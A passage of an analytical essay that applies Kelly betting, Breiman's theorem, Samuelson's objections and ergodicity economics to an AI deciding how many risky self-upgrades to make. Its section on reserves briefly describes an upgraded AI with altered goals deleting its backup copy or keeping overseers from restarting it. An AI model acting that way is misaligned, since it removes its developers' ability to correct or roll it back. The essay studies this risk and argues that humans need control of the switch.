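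Having a reserve matters much more than its size. An agent that holds back only 1% still grows by 4.7% per upgrade, and one that holds back one part in ten thousand grows by 0.2%. With a smaller reserve than that, the growth rate soon turns negative and falls steeply. An agent that stakes 44.5%, half the Kelly fraction, grows by 3.7%. That is 60% of the maximum, less than the three quarters that the smooth approximation gives, because a failure here removes a large part of the total in one step.

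Thorp's drawdown formula also fails for such a lumpy bet. At full Kelly, the agent's chance of ever falling to half its starting holdings or below is about 20%, not the 50% the formula gives. But when it does fall that far, it usually falls much further. For example, a failure on the first upgrade leaves it with 11% of its starting holdings.

### When the estimated risk is wrong

The gambler in the textbook knows the odds. An agent that is about to change itself has to estimate them, and in the running example the best stake is very sensitive to the estimate. If $r$ is the risk per upgrade and the gain is 10%, the Kelly fraction simplifies to

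$$f^* = 1 - 11r,$$

so each extra percentage point of risk takes 11 points off the stake. At a risk of 5%, the agent should stake 45%, and at about 9.1% it should refuse.

Suppose the agent believes that the risk is 1% and stakes 89%, but the true risk is 5%. Its growth rate is then

$$0.95\ln(1.089) + 0.05\ln(0.11) = -0.029,$$

a loss of about 3% per upgrade. After 100 upgrades, the median agent has suffered five failures and kept about 5% of its starting holdings. The mean is still 51 times the start, since every one of these upgrades is favourable in expected value. Had the agent known the true risk, it could have staked 45% and grown by 1.2% per upgrade. The break-even point for a stake of 89% is a true risk of 3.7%, so an agent that underestimates the danger by a factor of four is already past it.

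Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. An agent that believes the risk is 5% when it is really 1% stakes 45% and still grows by 3.8% per upgrade, compared with 6.2% if it had estimated the risk correctly.

Thorp found the same asymmetry in a smooth model. A bettor who stakes the full Kelly fraction for the estimated advantage has a growth rate of zero if the true advantage is half as large. The running example is worse because each failure takes so much at once. Thorp recommends assuming that the true advantage is smaller than the estimate, because investors' estimates tend to be too high. Some strategies look good only because somebody searched old data until a pattern appeared. Conditions also change, and a method that works attracts imitators who use up its advantage. In 1994 Thorp tested a sports-betting system with $50,000 and deliberately conservative estimates. It made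 $123,000 in 101 days of betting, compared with an expected profit of about $89,000, and he thought luck explained only part of the difference.

Hakobyan and Lototsky describe work by Rising and Wyner, who corrected for estimation error by pulling estimated returns towards the safe interest rate and found that this amounts to staking a fraction of Kelly. They also cite Han, Yu and Mathew, who showed that when returns are normally distributed, putting the estimates straight into the Kelly formula gives stakes that are too large on average. In the running example, half Kelly gives much the same protection. An agent that believes the risk is 1% but stakes only 44.5% is staking almost exactly the right amount if the true risk turns out to be 5%.

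In *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, Cherubini (2025) argues that the Kelly stake is too large even for a bettor who knows the odds, unless returns follow a lognormal distribution. He models markets in which time, in effect, speeds up and slows down at random. For an even-money bet that wins 53% of the time, growth by his measure turns negative at a stake of about 8%, rather than the 12% given by the usual formula. In a stock-market example, the best stake drops from 63.5% to between 37% and 46%, depending on the estimate of how irregularly time runs.

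His claim about growth is doubtful, however. Hakobyan and Lototsky derive the Kelly criterion from the law of large numbers for independent bets with a fixed distribution, which need not be lognormal. Cherubini averages over the possible clocks before taking the growth rate. In the 53% example, this gives the same formula that an agent with power-type utility and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 would maximize. Such an agent stakes less than one with logarithmic utility. His calculations do show that the choice of model can matter as much as the data. With a different distribution for the clock but the same variance, the growth curve lies much closer to Kelly's.

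For a self-upgrading agent, the data are also hard to get. If the true risk is 5% per upgrade, an agent still has a 36% chance of seeing no failure in its first 20 upgrades, and the chance of an unbroken clean record doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th. An agent that stakes everything can learn nothing from its own clean record, because it survives to examine the record only if no upgrade has failed. An agent that keeps a reserve can survive a failure and revise its estimate.

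### What could an AI hold back?

At the end of his paper, Kelly wrote that his theory requires a gambler who can reinvest profits and vary the amount staked. Upgrades that build on one another meet the first requirement. The question is whether an AI can vary its stake.

An AI can't stake only part of itself by upgrading 89% of its parameters and leaving the other 11% unchanged, because a ninth of a neural network is not a working system. The reserve must still be able to deliver part of what the agent values if the upgraded version fails completely. A failed upgrade must be unable to destroy, corrupt or take over the reserve, and somebody must notice the failure and turn to the reserve while it is still useful. Anything that fails either condition is part of the stake, even if it looks separate.

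**An unmodified copy** of the agent is the obvious thing to hold back. The agent saves the copy before each upgrade, and somebody starts it if the upgrade fails. This can work better than a Kelly stake, because the whole agent gets the 10% gain while a failure wastes only the effort of one attempt. If the copy is always up to date and somebody notices every failure at once, the agent grows by about 9.4% per upgrade and failures no longer ruin it.

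The agent's growth depends heavily on how old its saved copy is. If it saves only its original version, it can never be ruined, but each failure sends it back to the start. Failures happen on average once in a hundred upgrades, so its long-run growth rate is zero. If it keeps a copy that is always ten upgrades behind, each failure loses ten upgrades' worth of progress, and growth is still about 8.5%. The agent therefore has to keep updating its reserve copy, whereas a gambler's cash doesn't become obsolete.

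Refreshing a reserve can also introduce flaws into it. If a flaw takes fifteen upgrades to show and the oldest copy is ten upgrades old when it does, every copy has the flaw. Gong and colleagues describe agents whose stored shortcuts a later model may inherit through training, and these could contaminate a reserve in the same way. An older copy is more likely to be sound but less valuable, and the agent has to choose how old a copy to keep without knowing how long its flaws take to appear.

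An unmodified copy on another machine is good protection against an upgrade that doesn't run, because the broken version can't hurt the copy. It is much weaker protection against an upgrade that works very well but loses the old goals, which is the failure the agent would most like to insure against. The upgraded version would then be more capable than the copy, and may have reasons to delete it or to keep anyone from starting it.

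**A reversible change** has similar limits. The agent switches the new behaviour on and keeps the means to switch it off. But switching it off does not undo what the faulty version did in the meantime, such as spending money or deleting files. And if the change alters what the agent wants, the agent will not see a failure and will have no reason to go back. Someone the upgrade did not alter, such as the engineers or an older version of the system, therefore has to control the switch, and they have to be able to recognize a failure in a system more capable than they are. Conitzer's worry about people who approve changes they no longer understand applies here too.

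**A trial on a limited task** is closer to a gambler's partial stake. Suppose the upgraded version takes over a tenth of the agent's work and the old version keeps the rest. If the new version can't affect anything outside its tenth, the stake is 10% and the growth rate is 0.9% per upgrade. That is a small return for a bet whose Kelly fraction is 89%, so the agent may be tempted to end the trial and hand over all the work. It would then be staking everything, and the trial would lower the risk only to the extent that it had revealed failures. A flaw that appears only when the system has wider responsibilities would go unnoticed in the trial.

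**Separate successors** would let the agent spread its bets. Suppose it divides its resources among ten successors, each of which goes through a different upgrade with an independent 1% risk of failure. After each round, the survivors pool their resources and divide them into ten again. The total then grows by about 8.5% per round, provided the agent also keeps a sliver out of the upgrades in case all ten fail together, which has a probability of $10^{-20}$. This is higher than the 6.2% from a single bet with a Kelly-sized reserve because the losses are small and frequent instead of rare and enormous.

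Dividing the resources helps only if the ten bets are independent, though. If the ten successors adopt the same change, they are like Conitzer's tenants with candles in the same house, and the division achieves nothing. One successor with altered goals could also turn on the other nine, in which case the ten bets are one bet. The calculation further assumes that ten systems with a tenth of the resources each are together worth as much as one large system, which need not be true of hard research problems.

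In each of these arrangements, the conditions hold only to some degree of reliability. Suppose an agent puts its whole self through each upgrade and has a backup that rescues it from 99% of failures. Its risk of ruin drops from 1% to 0.01% per upgrade, and its chance of surviving 500 upgrades rises from 0.7% to 95%. That is an enormous improvement, but the logarithmic criterion doesn't register it. The expected logarithm includes a 0.01% chance of zero, and

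$$0.9999\ln(1.1) + 0.0001\ln(0) = -\infty.$$

An agent that applies the criterion strictly must refuse the upgrade, and would have to refuse it even if the risk were one in a trillion. It can stake the Kelly fraction of 89% only if it has a reserve that is certain to survive. Without one, any upgrade stakes 100%, and the criterion ranks every risky upgrade below doing nothing.

### A reserve that is too small to continue

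Even if a reserve survives, the saved copy may be too weak to resume the research, or the developers may cancel the project after a large enough loss. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this situation for a gambler or investor. The agent chooses one fixed stake in advance to maximize the expected logarithm of its final holdings, then plays a set number of rounds with fixed, independent odds. If its holdings fall to a threshold $L$ or below, the game ends at once and the agent is left with a smaller amount $S$.

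Zhang and colleagues prove that if holdings move continuously, the best fixed stake is always strictly below the Kelly fraction, as long as the agent could reach the threshold in the time available. The reason is visible once the objective is in the form

$$\ln\frac{W_0}{L} + m \times (\text{expected rounds played}) - \ln\frac{L}{S} \times P(\text{reaching the threshold}),$$

where $W_0$ is the starting amount, $m$ is the growth rate without a threshold, and the whole expression measures holdings relative to $L$. At the Kelly fraction, $m$ is at its peak, so staking slightly less costs almost no growth. But it lowers the chance of reaching the threshold and lengthens the expected game, and both of these gains are proportional to the cut. A small cut therefore always pays. Staking more than Kelly makes all three parts worse.

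In the main example, an even-money bet wins 55% of the time and the Kelly fraction is 10%. Over a very long game, an agent that starts with 2.7 times the threshold does best with a stake of 6.8%, and one that starts with 7.4 times the threshold does best with 8.3%. The further the agent is from the threshold, the closer the best stake comes to 10%. For an agent that loses a great deal at the threshold, the best stake first falls as the game gets longer, then partly recovers but stays below the Kelly fraction. It recovers because the one-off loss at the threshold matters less relative to the growth over many rounds.

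A researcher who watched this agent without knowing about the threshold would conclude that it was unusually risk-averse. Chen's agent could mislead an observer in a similar way, because it was cautious near a catastrophe even though its utility was linear.

Suppose the agent in the running example can't continue if it falls below 20% of its starting value. If it stakes 89%, a failure on the first upgrade leaves 11% and ends the series. If it stakes 80%, the same failure leaves 20%, which is just enough to continue, and the growth rate drops only from 6.2% to 6.0%.

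The theorem has an exception when losses come in jumps, as failed upgrades do. A large loss can take the agent well past the threshold, and if the amount $S$ that it keeps is close to $L$, it ends up with more than the loss alone would have left it. Zhang and colleagues give the case of an agent with 105 units, a threshold of 100 and a guaranteed remainder of 90. One loss at a stake of 22% would leave it with about 82, but the guarantee means it keeps 90. Near such a threshold, the best stake can be higher than Kelly's. Zhang and colleagues compare this to limited liability, which lets the owners of a company in trouble gamble partly with their creditors' money. An AI would be in this position if its developers guaranteed it a decent fallback whatever it did, and its failed upgrades harmed mainly other people.

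The proof also assumes that the remainder $S$ is above zero. If ruin leaves nothing, the penalty $\ln(L/S)$ becomes infinite, and the agent can accept only stakes that cannot take it to the threshold. No stake meets that condition if the agent's fortune moves continuously, but some small ones do if it plays separate rounds. For example, an agent that starts with 7.4 times the threshold and plays 50 even-money rounds can stake up to 3.9% each time, since even 50 losses in a row would leave it just above the threshold. An AI that has to put its whole self through the upgrade can't limit its stake this way, so one failure would ruin it. The model also keeps the threshold and the agent's stake fixed, although a real agent would presumably stake less after a loss brought it near the threshold.

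## Does rationality require maximising long-run growth?

Kelly recommended his fraction to gamblers who reinvest their winnings and play for a very long time. Ross (1999) notes that some later writers went further, suggesting that the long-run superiority of growth maximization makes any other choice irrational. If they are right, an AI with linear utility that accepts every upgrade is making a mistake after all. Their case draws on a theorem by the statistician Leo Breiman, the idea that growth maximizers end up owning most of the wealth, and the physicist Ole Peters's argument that an average over possible outcomes is of little use to someone who will live through only one of them.

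### Breiman's theorem

Kelly compared only gamblers who stake a fixed fraction of their money. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), allowed a rival to use any rule, including rules that depend on everything that has happened so far. He assumed that the gambler plays the same game repeatedly, in independent rounds with known odds, that money is infinitely divisible, and that the gambler can always keep some of it in reserve.

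Let $S_n^*$ be the Kelly bettor's money after $n$ rounds and $S_n$ the rival's. Let $g^*$ be the highest growth rate available, and $g_k$ the expected growth, in logarithms, of the rival's money in round $k$. If the rival never takes a bet that could leave them with nothing, then with probability one

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(g^* - g_k) = \infty \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{S_n^*}{S_n} = \infty.$$

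The sum on the left is the total growth that the rival gives up by not betting as Kelly would. In the game with a 60% chance of winning at even money, a gambler who stakes 30% instead of 20% gives up about 0.5% per round. If they do this forever, the total is infinite, and the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to theirs eventually exceeds any number. If they switch to 20% after 100 rounds, the total and the gap are both finite. When people say that Kelly betting beats any "essentially different" strategy, they mean any strategy for which the sum is infinite.

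Breiman also proved that no strategy essentially different from Kelly betting reaches a very distant target as quickly on average. The delay equals the growth given up divided by $g^*$, so the gambler who staked 30% for 100 rounds reaches the target about 27 rounds late.

More surprisingly, he also showed that the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's, averaged over all possible histories, is never above 1. This holds even for the gambler who stakes everything, whose mean wealth after 100 rounds is 83 million, against 50 for the Kelly bettor. That gambler has money only if every bet wins, and in that history the Kelly bettor is also immensely rich.

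Breiman concluded that Kelly's strategy was "by all reasonable standards" the best in the long run. But he also wrote that how much to bet depends on the gambler's goal, and he examined games with a limited number of rounds. A gambler who has one toss left and half the money they need should bet everything, while a Kelly bettor in that position has no chance of reaching the target. Breiman proved that with many tosses left, the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching a target is close to the best possible.

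### Samuelson's objection

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson conceded that someone who maximizes the mean logarithm of wealth will beat him, with odds that approach certainty as the number of plays grows. But he had argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971) that this does not make the strategy optimal, or even approximately optimal, for any finite number of rounds, however large.

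An agent whose utility is the square root of its money shows why. If it stakes a fraction $f$ on the 60% bet, one round multiplies its expected utility by

$$0.6\sqrt{1+f} + 0.4\sqrt{1-f},$$

which is largest at $f = 5/13$, or about 38%. Since the rounds are independent, the expected utility of a whole series is the product of these factors, and the agent does best by making each factor as large as it can. It therefore stakes 38% whether it has one round left or a million. Its money grows by only 0.1% per round at that stake, against 2.0% for the Kelly bettor.

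| Rounds | Chance that the Kelly bettor is ahead | Expected square-root utility, 20% stake | Expected square-root utility, 38% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 82% | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.0 million | 330 million |

After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly bettor is almost certainly richer, but the other agent's expected utility is about a hundred times higher. The difference comes from the 0.1% of histories in which that agent wins at least 648 times. More rounds make those histories rarer, but the agent's winnings in them grow faster than their probability shrinks. As Samuelson put it, the growth-maximizing strategy is never a good approximation for an agent of this kind.

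William Ziemba, who has written on Kelly methods with Thorp, largely concedes the point in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). He says supporters of the strategy never claimed that it maximizes utility functions other than log utility, and he agrees that a long series of bets does not guarantee a gain. In a simulation he reports, a gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an advantage of 14%. Over 1,000 runs with the full Kelly stake, the median final wealth was 17,269, but 13% of runs ended no higher than they began, and the worst ended at 18. With half the Kelly stake, the worst run ended at 145.

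Part of the remaining dispute is over what "better in the long run" means. Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought the phrase fairly describes a strategy that eventually stays ahead for good, but added that this does not necessarily mean an investor with a finite life should adopt it. That seems right. The theorem shows which strategy will almost certainly make an agent richer, and an agent that cares about more than that can reasonably choose another.

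### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

*Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) recounts a related argument that Samuelson heard over lunch. He offered colleagues a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead.

He was right about the odds. He needed only 34 wins in 100 tosses to make a profit, and his chance of getting fewer was about 0.04%. But Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring them to, must also refuse the series. After 99 tosses, this person would refuse the last one whatever had happened so far. That makes the 99th toss in effect the last, so they would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

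The condition about every level of wealth matters. Samuelson noted in a footnote that a long series could be worthwhile if a person would accept the single bet once they were richer, and if losses did not become infinitely painful at lower levels of wealth. Ross later argued that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) considers people who mind a risk of a fixed size less as they get richer, and reports a result stronger than Samuelson's original claim.

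An AI cannot use the colleague's reasoning to justify a series of upgrades that each stake everything. Repeating the colleague's bet reduces the chance of an overall loss from one half to almost nothing, but in the running example, making 100 upgrades instead of one raises the chance of losing everything from 1% to 63%.

Samuelson also attacked the rule behind his colleague's answer, which is to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Suppose X offers a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z offers a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. The rule favours X over Y, because X will probably bring a gain, and Y over Z, because Z will probably bring a loss. But it also favours Z over X, which makes the preferences circular. Z does better than X unless X brings its small gain and Z its small loss, which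 happens only 26% of the time.

A defender of Kelly can answer the objection that it leads to circular preferences. Growth rates are numbers, so if one strategy grows faster than a second and the second faster than a third, the first grows faster than the third. Circular preferences arise when someone instead compares strategies by which is more likely to be ahead after a limited number of rounds.

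### Do growth maximizers inherit the market?

The selection argument applies Breiman's result to a population of bettors. Suppose that several bettors repeatedly face favourable bets, reinvest everything and never change their strategies, and that one of them uses the Kelly fraction. The Kelly bettor's share of their total wealth approaches 100%. Proponents conclude that if the world rewards growth maximisers in this way, other ways of betting are mistakes that competition will weed out.

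Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of selection in a 1992 market model where investors' trades set the prices. The successful rule was to "bet one's beliefs", dividing one's money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Breiman had found the same rule for a gambler who must spread all their money over mutually exclusive outcomes, whatever odds the house offers. Researchers quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Finance* found that in their model, only the Kelly rule grows faster than its rivals at the prices it creates. Away from the steady state where the Kelly rule sets prices, however, the best strategy depends on who else is in the market.

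Selection takes longer in a larger population. If a million Kelly bettors and a million gamblers who stake everything each start with 1 and play their own independent series of 60% bets, about 37 of the gamblers are left after 20 rounds. Each holds just over a million, and together they own about 95% of all the money. After 40 rounds, almost certainly none of them is left and the Kelly bettors hold everything. Someone who looked at the market after 20 rounds would think that staking everything was the better strategy.

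Real investors also choose how much to spend, and this weakens the link between selection and Kelly betting. Blume and Easley, and separately Alvaro Sandroni, showed in 2000 that when investors in a complete market (where they can trade on every possible outcome) choose how much to save, those with correct expectations eventually dominate, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley's *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010) lists further conditions, including that investors discount the future at the same rate and that total consumption is bounded. If markets are incomplete or consumption grows too quickly, selection for correct beliefs can also fail.

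Even where selection works perfectly, it follows that everyone ought to choose as the agents who end up with the money do only if everyone should want to be one of those agents. The square-root agent does want money, but it knowingly accepts that it will probably have less than the Kelly bettor in return for a small chance of having vastly more. We can use selection to predict which AI systems will remain after many rounds of competition, but it gives the square-root agent no reason to think it has chosen badly.

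### Peters's gamble

Peters questions whether expected values should be used at all. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) repeats his standard example, a fair coin that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The player can accept or reject the bet but cannot stake less.

Expected wealth after one round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 times the original, so the ensemble average, the average over many imagined parallel players, grows by 5% per round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the mean is 131 times the starting wealth, but the median player has half a percent of it left, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

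A process is ergodic, in Peters and Adamou's sense, if the ensemble average equals the average that one player experiences over time. Wealth in this game is not. (If the player could stake part of their money, the best stake would be 25%, and wealth would grow by 0.6% per round. A stake above half would make it shrink.)

Samuelson knew that average wealth can grow while the typical investor loses money. According to Fight Finance, a set of teaching notes, his 1971 paper includes an investment that returns $2.70 or $0.30 for each dollar. At even odds, its mean grows by 50% per round while the typical investor loses 10%. Samuelson held that the investor's utility function decides whether the gamble is worth taking, but Peters and Adamou argue that the expected value is irrelevant to an individual, who has no access to the other players in the ensemble.

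Under their alternative, an agent should prefer one course of action to another if the probability that it leaves the agent with more wealth approaches one over time. To apply this criterion, they look for an increasing function of wealth, which they call the ergodicity transformation, whose average rate of change over time equals its expected rate of change. The agent then maximizes that expected rate.

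When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, an agent maximises long-run growth by maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth, which is Kelly's criterion. When each round adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the agent should instead maximise expected wealth, as if its utility were linear. Peters and Adamou show that for any utility function whose inverse is twice differentiable, there are wealth dynamics under which maximising expected utility also maximises long-run growth. They therefore interpret the utility function as a description of the agent's circumstances, whereas economists usually interpret it as a description of the agent's tastes.

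On this reading, the square-root agent has the wrong utility function for a game in which gains compound. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters had already objected to square-root utility, arguing that people can justify reckless behaviour by abusing the freedom to pick a utility function. The same function would suit a game in which each success added a fixed amount to the square root of wealth. So a self-upgrading AI would have to know how its abilities grow before it could know how cautious to be. Peters and Adamou's approach would support linear utility if each success added a fixed amount to those abilities, and logarithmic utility if each success multiplied them. An AI that has made only a few upgrades may be unable to tell which pattern its abilities follow.

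### The critics of ergodicity economics

Peters and Adamou say that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", because someone who accepts the coin game with linear utility is certain to lose utility in the long run. This is true of a player who never stops. But expected utility is a way of ranking gambles, not a forecast of what the player will have, and the linear agent that accepted all 500 upgrades used it knowing the odds. The fact that wealth is non-ergodic does not show that this agent made a mistake.

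Samuelson also objected that the growth argument relies on infinite time. In a paper about the mathematician Karl Menger, Peters (2011) replies that the expected value relies on infinitely many parallel universes. He argues that real time, though finite, can be long, whereas there is only one world, so the burden of proof lies with whoever uses expected values. He acknowledges that the time average, unlike the expected value, requires an assumption about how one round leads to the next. An agent that faces a gamble only once has no time average to use but still has to choose.

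Economists have been harsher. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, cites a 2020 article by Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang among those that criticize Peters for misunderstanding expected utility theory. Toda's own complaint is that the approach yields too few predictions that anyone could test. He compares the two theories on an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset. If shares return $\mu$ on average with volatility $\sigma$, and the safe asset returns $r$, the growth maximizer puts a share

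$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r}{\sigma^2}$$

of their wealth into shares, while an investor with risk-aversion coefficient $\gamma$ puts in $\theta/\gamma$. If shares return 6 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the growth maximizer borrows in order to hold 150% of their wealth in shares. An investor with $\gamma = 3$ holds 50%. The two theories agree only when $\gamma = 1$, which is logarithmic utility.

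Toda then asks what growth maximization recommends to someone who earns, spends and saves over three periods of life. He says a first-year doctoral student could set up this problem in standard economic theory, and he doubts that Peters's approach can solve it. The difficulty is real, because an agent that only wants its wealth to grow would never spend any. For an AI, the corresponding problem is when to stop upgrading and use its abilities.

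"Pseudoscience" seems too strong. Toda accepts that the investment problem gives a testable prediction. That prediction is more definite than its rival because it leaves no coefficient to fit. Several of his other points, such as the small number of Peters's papers in economics journals and Peters's sharp language about Menger, concern how the group behaves and leave open whether its claims are true. Peters and Adamou make a similar complaint about the other side, quoting a 2017 review by four economists who concluded that expected utility theory and its relatives "fail to offer useful predictions" of what people do.

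### Do people adjust to the game?

If utility reflects circumstances, the same people should behave differently when the rules of a gamble change. David Meder and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen and reported the result in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Their subjects chose between gambles under two sets of rules. Wins and losses were multiples of the subject's current wealth under one set and fixed amounts under the other.

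The subjects' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility under the multiplicative rules and roughly linear utility under the additive ones. In each game, that is the utility function that makes wealth grow fastest. Meder and colleagues stress the change in utility more than the logarithmic fit, since someone with fixed risk aversion has no obvious reason to take more risk under the additive rules. They limit their conclusion to the subjects they tested.

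Toda points out that this was the only experiment Peters cited in his best-known paper, and that Doctor, Wakker and Wang had also criticized it. Peters and Adamou (2026) describe the recent experimental evidence for such shifts as robust. Even if it is, it only shows how people choose in games where wealth goes up and down and play continues. That would make it more plausible that growth matters to creatures shaped by repeated risks, but it can't show that an agent with other preferences is irrational.

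### A few large upgrades

Breiman's guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many rounds, but an AI may make only a few large upgrades. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a study in *Management Science*, found that a moderate number of plays can be enough for the Kelly bettor's advantage to show when risk is low, but that it can take many more when the bets are risky, as many business ventures are.

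In the running example, failures are rare and very large, so an agent that keeps the Kelly reserve of 11% can take a long time to overtake one that stakes everything each time. The agent that stakes everything is ahead until its first failure, because it gains 10% from each success and the other gains only 8.9%. After ten upgrades, there is a 90% chance that it holds 2.59 against the other's 2.35. The agent with the reserve is more likely than not to be ahead only from the 69th upgrade, and that probability reaches 95% at the 299th.

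Suppose, then, that an AI expects to make ten upgrades and chooses the strategy that will probably leave it better off. It will stake everything and accept a 10% chance of ruin. Keeping the reserve would almost certainly win over thousands of upgrades, but that doesn't help an AI that will never make that many. It might still keep the reserve, because ending with nothing would be much worse than ending with 10% less. But that is a judgement about how much the outcomes matter to it, which is the sort of thing a utility function represents.

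### When every upgrade stakes everything

The growth criterion has a different problem when the agent has no reserve. Breiman calls a game favourable if some strategy makes the player's money grow without limit with probability one. The running example is unfavourable by that definition, despite its expected gain of 8.9%, because an agent that has to stake everything has a growth rate of zero if it declines and minus infinity if it keeps accepting.

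The criterion therefore ranks never upgrading above upgrading forever, but it cannot distinguish between two agents that both upgrade forever. Suppose one takes a 1% risk of ruin at each upgrade and the other a one-in-a-million risk. After 500 upgrades, the first has a 0.7% chance of having survived and the second a 99.95% chance. But both are certain to be ruined eventually, so both have a long-run growth rate of minus infinity.

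The problem is harder still if the agent plans to stop. An agent that stops after ten upgrades has a 90% chance of holding 2.6 for good and a 10% chance of holding nothing. Peters and Adamou's rule selects the option that leaves the agent with more wealth with a probability that approaches one. Neither option meets that test, because the probability that stopping after ten upgrades beats never starting stays at 90% however long the agent waits. Maximising the expected logarithm does rule out the ten upgrades, but it also rules out any upgrade with a chance of total ruin, however small.

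Peters and Adamou describe growth optimality as a preference for more wealth over less when the passage of time reduces uncertainty. They also require the growth rate to be ergodic, which rules out a process that splits into separate branches with different long-run rates. A gambler who keeps a reserve meets this requirement because good and bad luck even out over many bets. An agent that risks irreversible ruin a few times and then stops does not, because it ends up permanently in one of two branches, ruin or survival. The same is true if it keeps upgrading but its risk per upgrade falls so quickly that it has some chance of never being ruined.

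Such an agent therefore cannot use the growth rate to decide how many upgrades to make. To choose between stopping after ten and stopping after a hundred, it has to weigh a 90% chance of holding 2.6 against a 37% chance of holding 13,781.

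## Which utility functions stop in time, and which refuse every upgrade?

To choose between those two plans, an agent needs a utility function, which specifies how much better 13,781 is than 2.6. With square-root utility, ten upgrades have an expected utility of 1.5 and a hundred have 43, so the agent makes the hundred. A more sharply curved function can reverse that choice. But with the curved functions that economists use most often, an agent never makes some of the upgrades and then stops.

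### Power utility

These functions all have the form

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \ \ (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u(x) = \ln x \ \ (\gamma = 1),$$

where $\gamma$ is the risk-aversion coefficient. A coefficient of 0 gives linear utility, one half gives square-root utility and 1 gives logarithmic utility.

If $\gamma$ is below 1, ruin has a utility of zero. An agent that holds $x$ then accepts the upgrade in the running example if

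$$0.99\,(1.1x)^{1-\gamma} > x^{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad 0.99 \times 1.1^{1-\gamma} > 1.$$

The holdings cancel, as they did for the linear agent. Solving for $\gamma$ gives

$$\gamma < 1 + \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 0.895.$$

An agent below this threshold accepts every upgrade, and one above it refuses the first. The decision does not depend on $x$, so it stays the same however rich the agent becomes. Planning ahead makes no difference, because every remaining upgrade multiplies expected utility by the same factor.

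The highest risk such an agent tolerates per upgrade falls as $\gamma$ rises, from 9.1% for linear utility ($\gamma = 0$) to 4.7% for square-root utility ($\gamma = 0.5$) and about 0.1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. It is zero when $\gamma \geq 1$, because ruin then has a utility of minus infinity.

An agent that assigns ruin a utility of minus infinity won't accept any chance of it, whatever the prize. This is a serious defect in a guide to action, since people risk death crossing roads to earn money and few of us would call them irrational. A worse problem appears if refusing is also risky. An AI that declines an upgrade still runs on hardware that can burn, and its developers may withdraw it anyway. Suppose the chance of ruin is one in a billion if it declines and 99% if it accepts. Both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent can't tell which is better.

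### Giving ruin a finite value

The obvious repair is to decide how bad ruin is and give it a number. Let ruin have a utility of 0, and let the agent's utility otherwise be

$$u(x) = 5 + \ln x,$$

so that at the start, when $x = 1$, it stands 5 above ruin. This agent regards ruin as exactly as bad as being left for good with $e^{-5}$, or 1/148, of what it started with.

A successful upgrade adds $\ln 1.1$, about 0.095, to its utility, and a failure takes it to zero. It gains on average from one more upgrade if

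$$0.99\,(u + \ln 1.1) > u, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad u < 99 \ln 1.1 \approx 9.44.$$

The agent has become the burglar, with utility in place of loot, and looking one step ahead is again enough.

The agent starts with a utility of 5 and accepts 47 upgrades, then stops for good. It has a 62% chance of surviving them all, in which case its utility is 9.48 and it has 88 times its original holdings. It would also choose ten upgrades over a hundred, though only narrowly (an expected utility of 5.38 against 5.32).

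The number 5 was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. An agent that starts 8 above ruin accepts 16 upgrades and has an 85% chance of survival, while one that starts 1 above ruin accepts 89 and has a 41% chance. An agent that starts more than 9.44 above ruin, meaning it considers ruin at least as bad as keeping one part in 12,500 of what it has, refuses the first upgrade. As long as ruin is even slightly worse than the starting point, the agent never accepts more than 99 upgrades, so its chance of survival never falls below 37%.

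Higher coefficients work the same way. For $\gamma = 2$ the function becomes $6 - 1/x$, and for $\gamma = 3$ it becomes $5.5 - 1/(2x^2)$, both with ruin set to 0. These also start at 5 and initially rise at the same rate as the logarithm. The table shows how many upgrades each agent accepts and its chance of surviving them, at different levels of risk with the usual 10% gain.

| Risk per upgrade | Logarithmic | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
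|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 47 (62%) | 6 (94%) | 3 (97%) |
| 0.1% | 947 (39%) | 29 (97%) | 15 (98.5%) |
| 0.01% | 9,947 (37%) | 53 (99.5%) | 27 (99.7%) |

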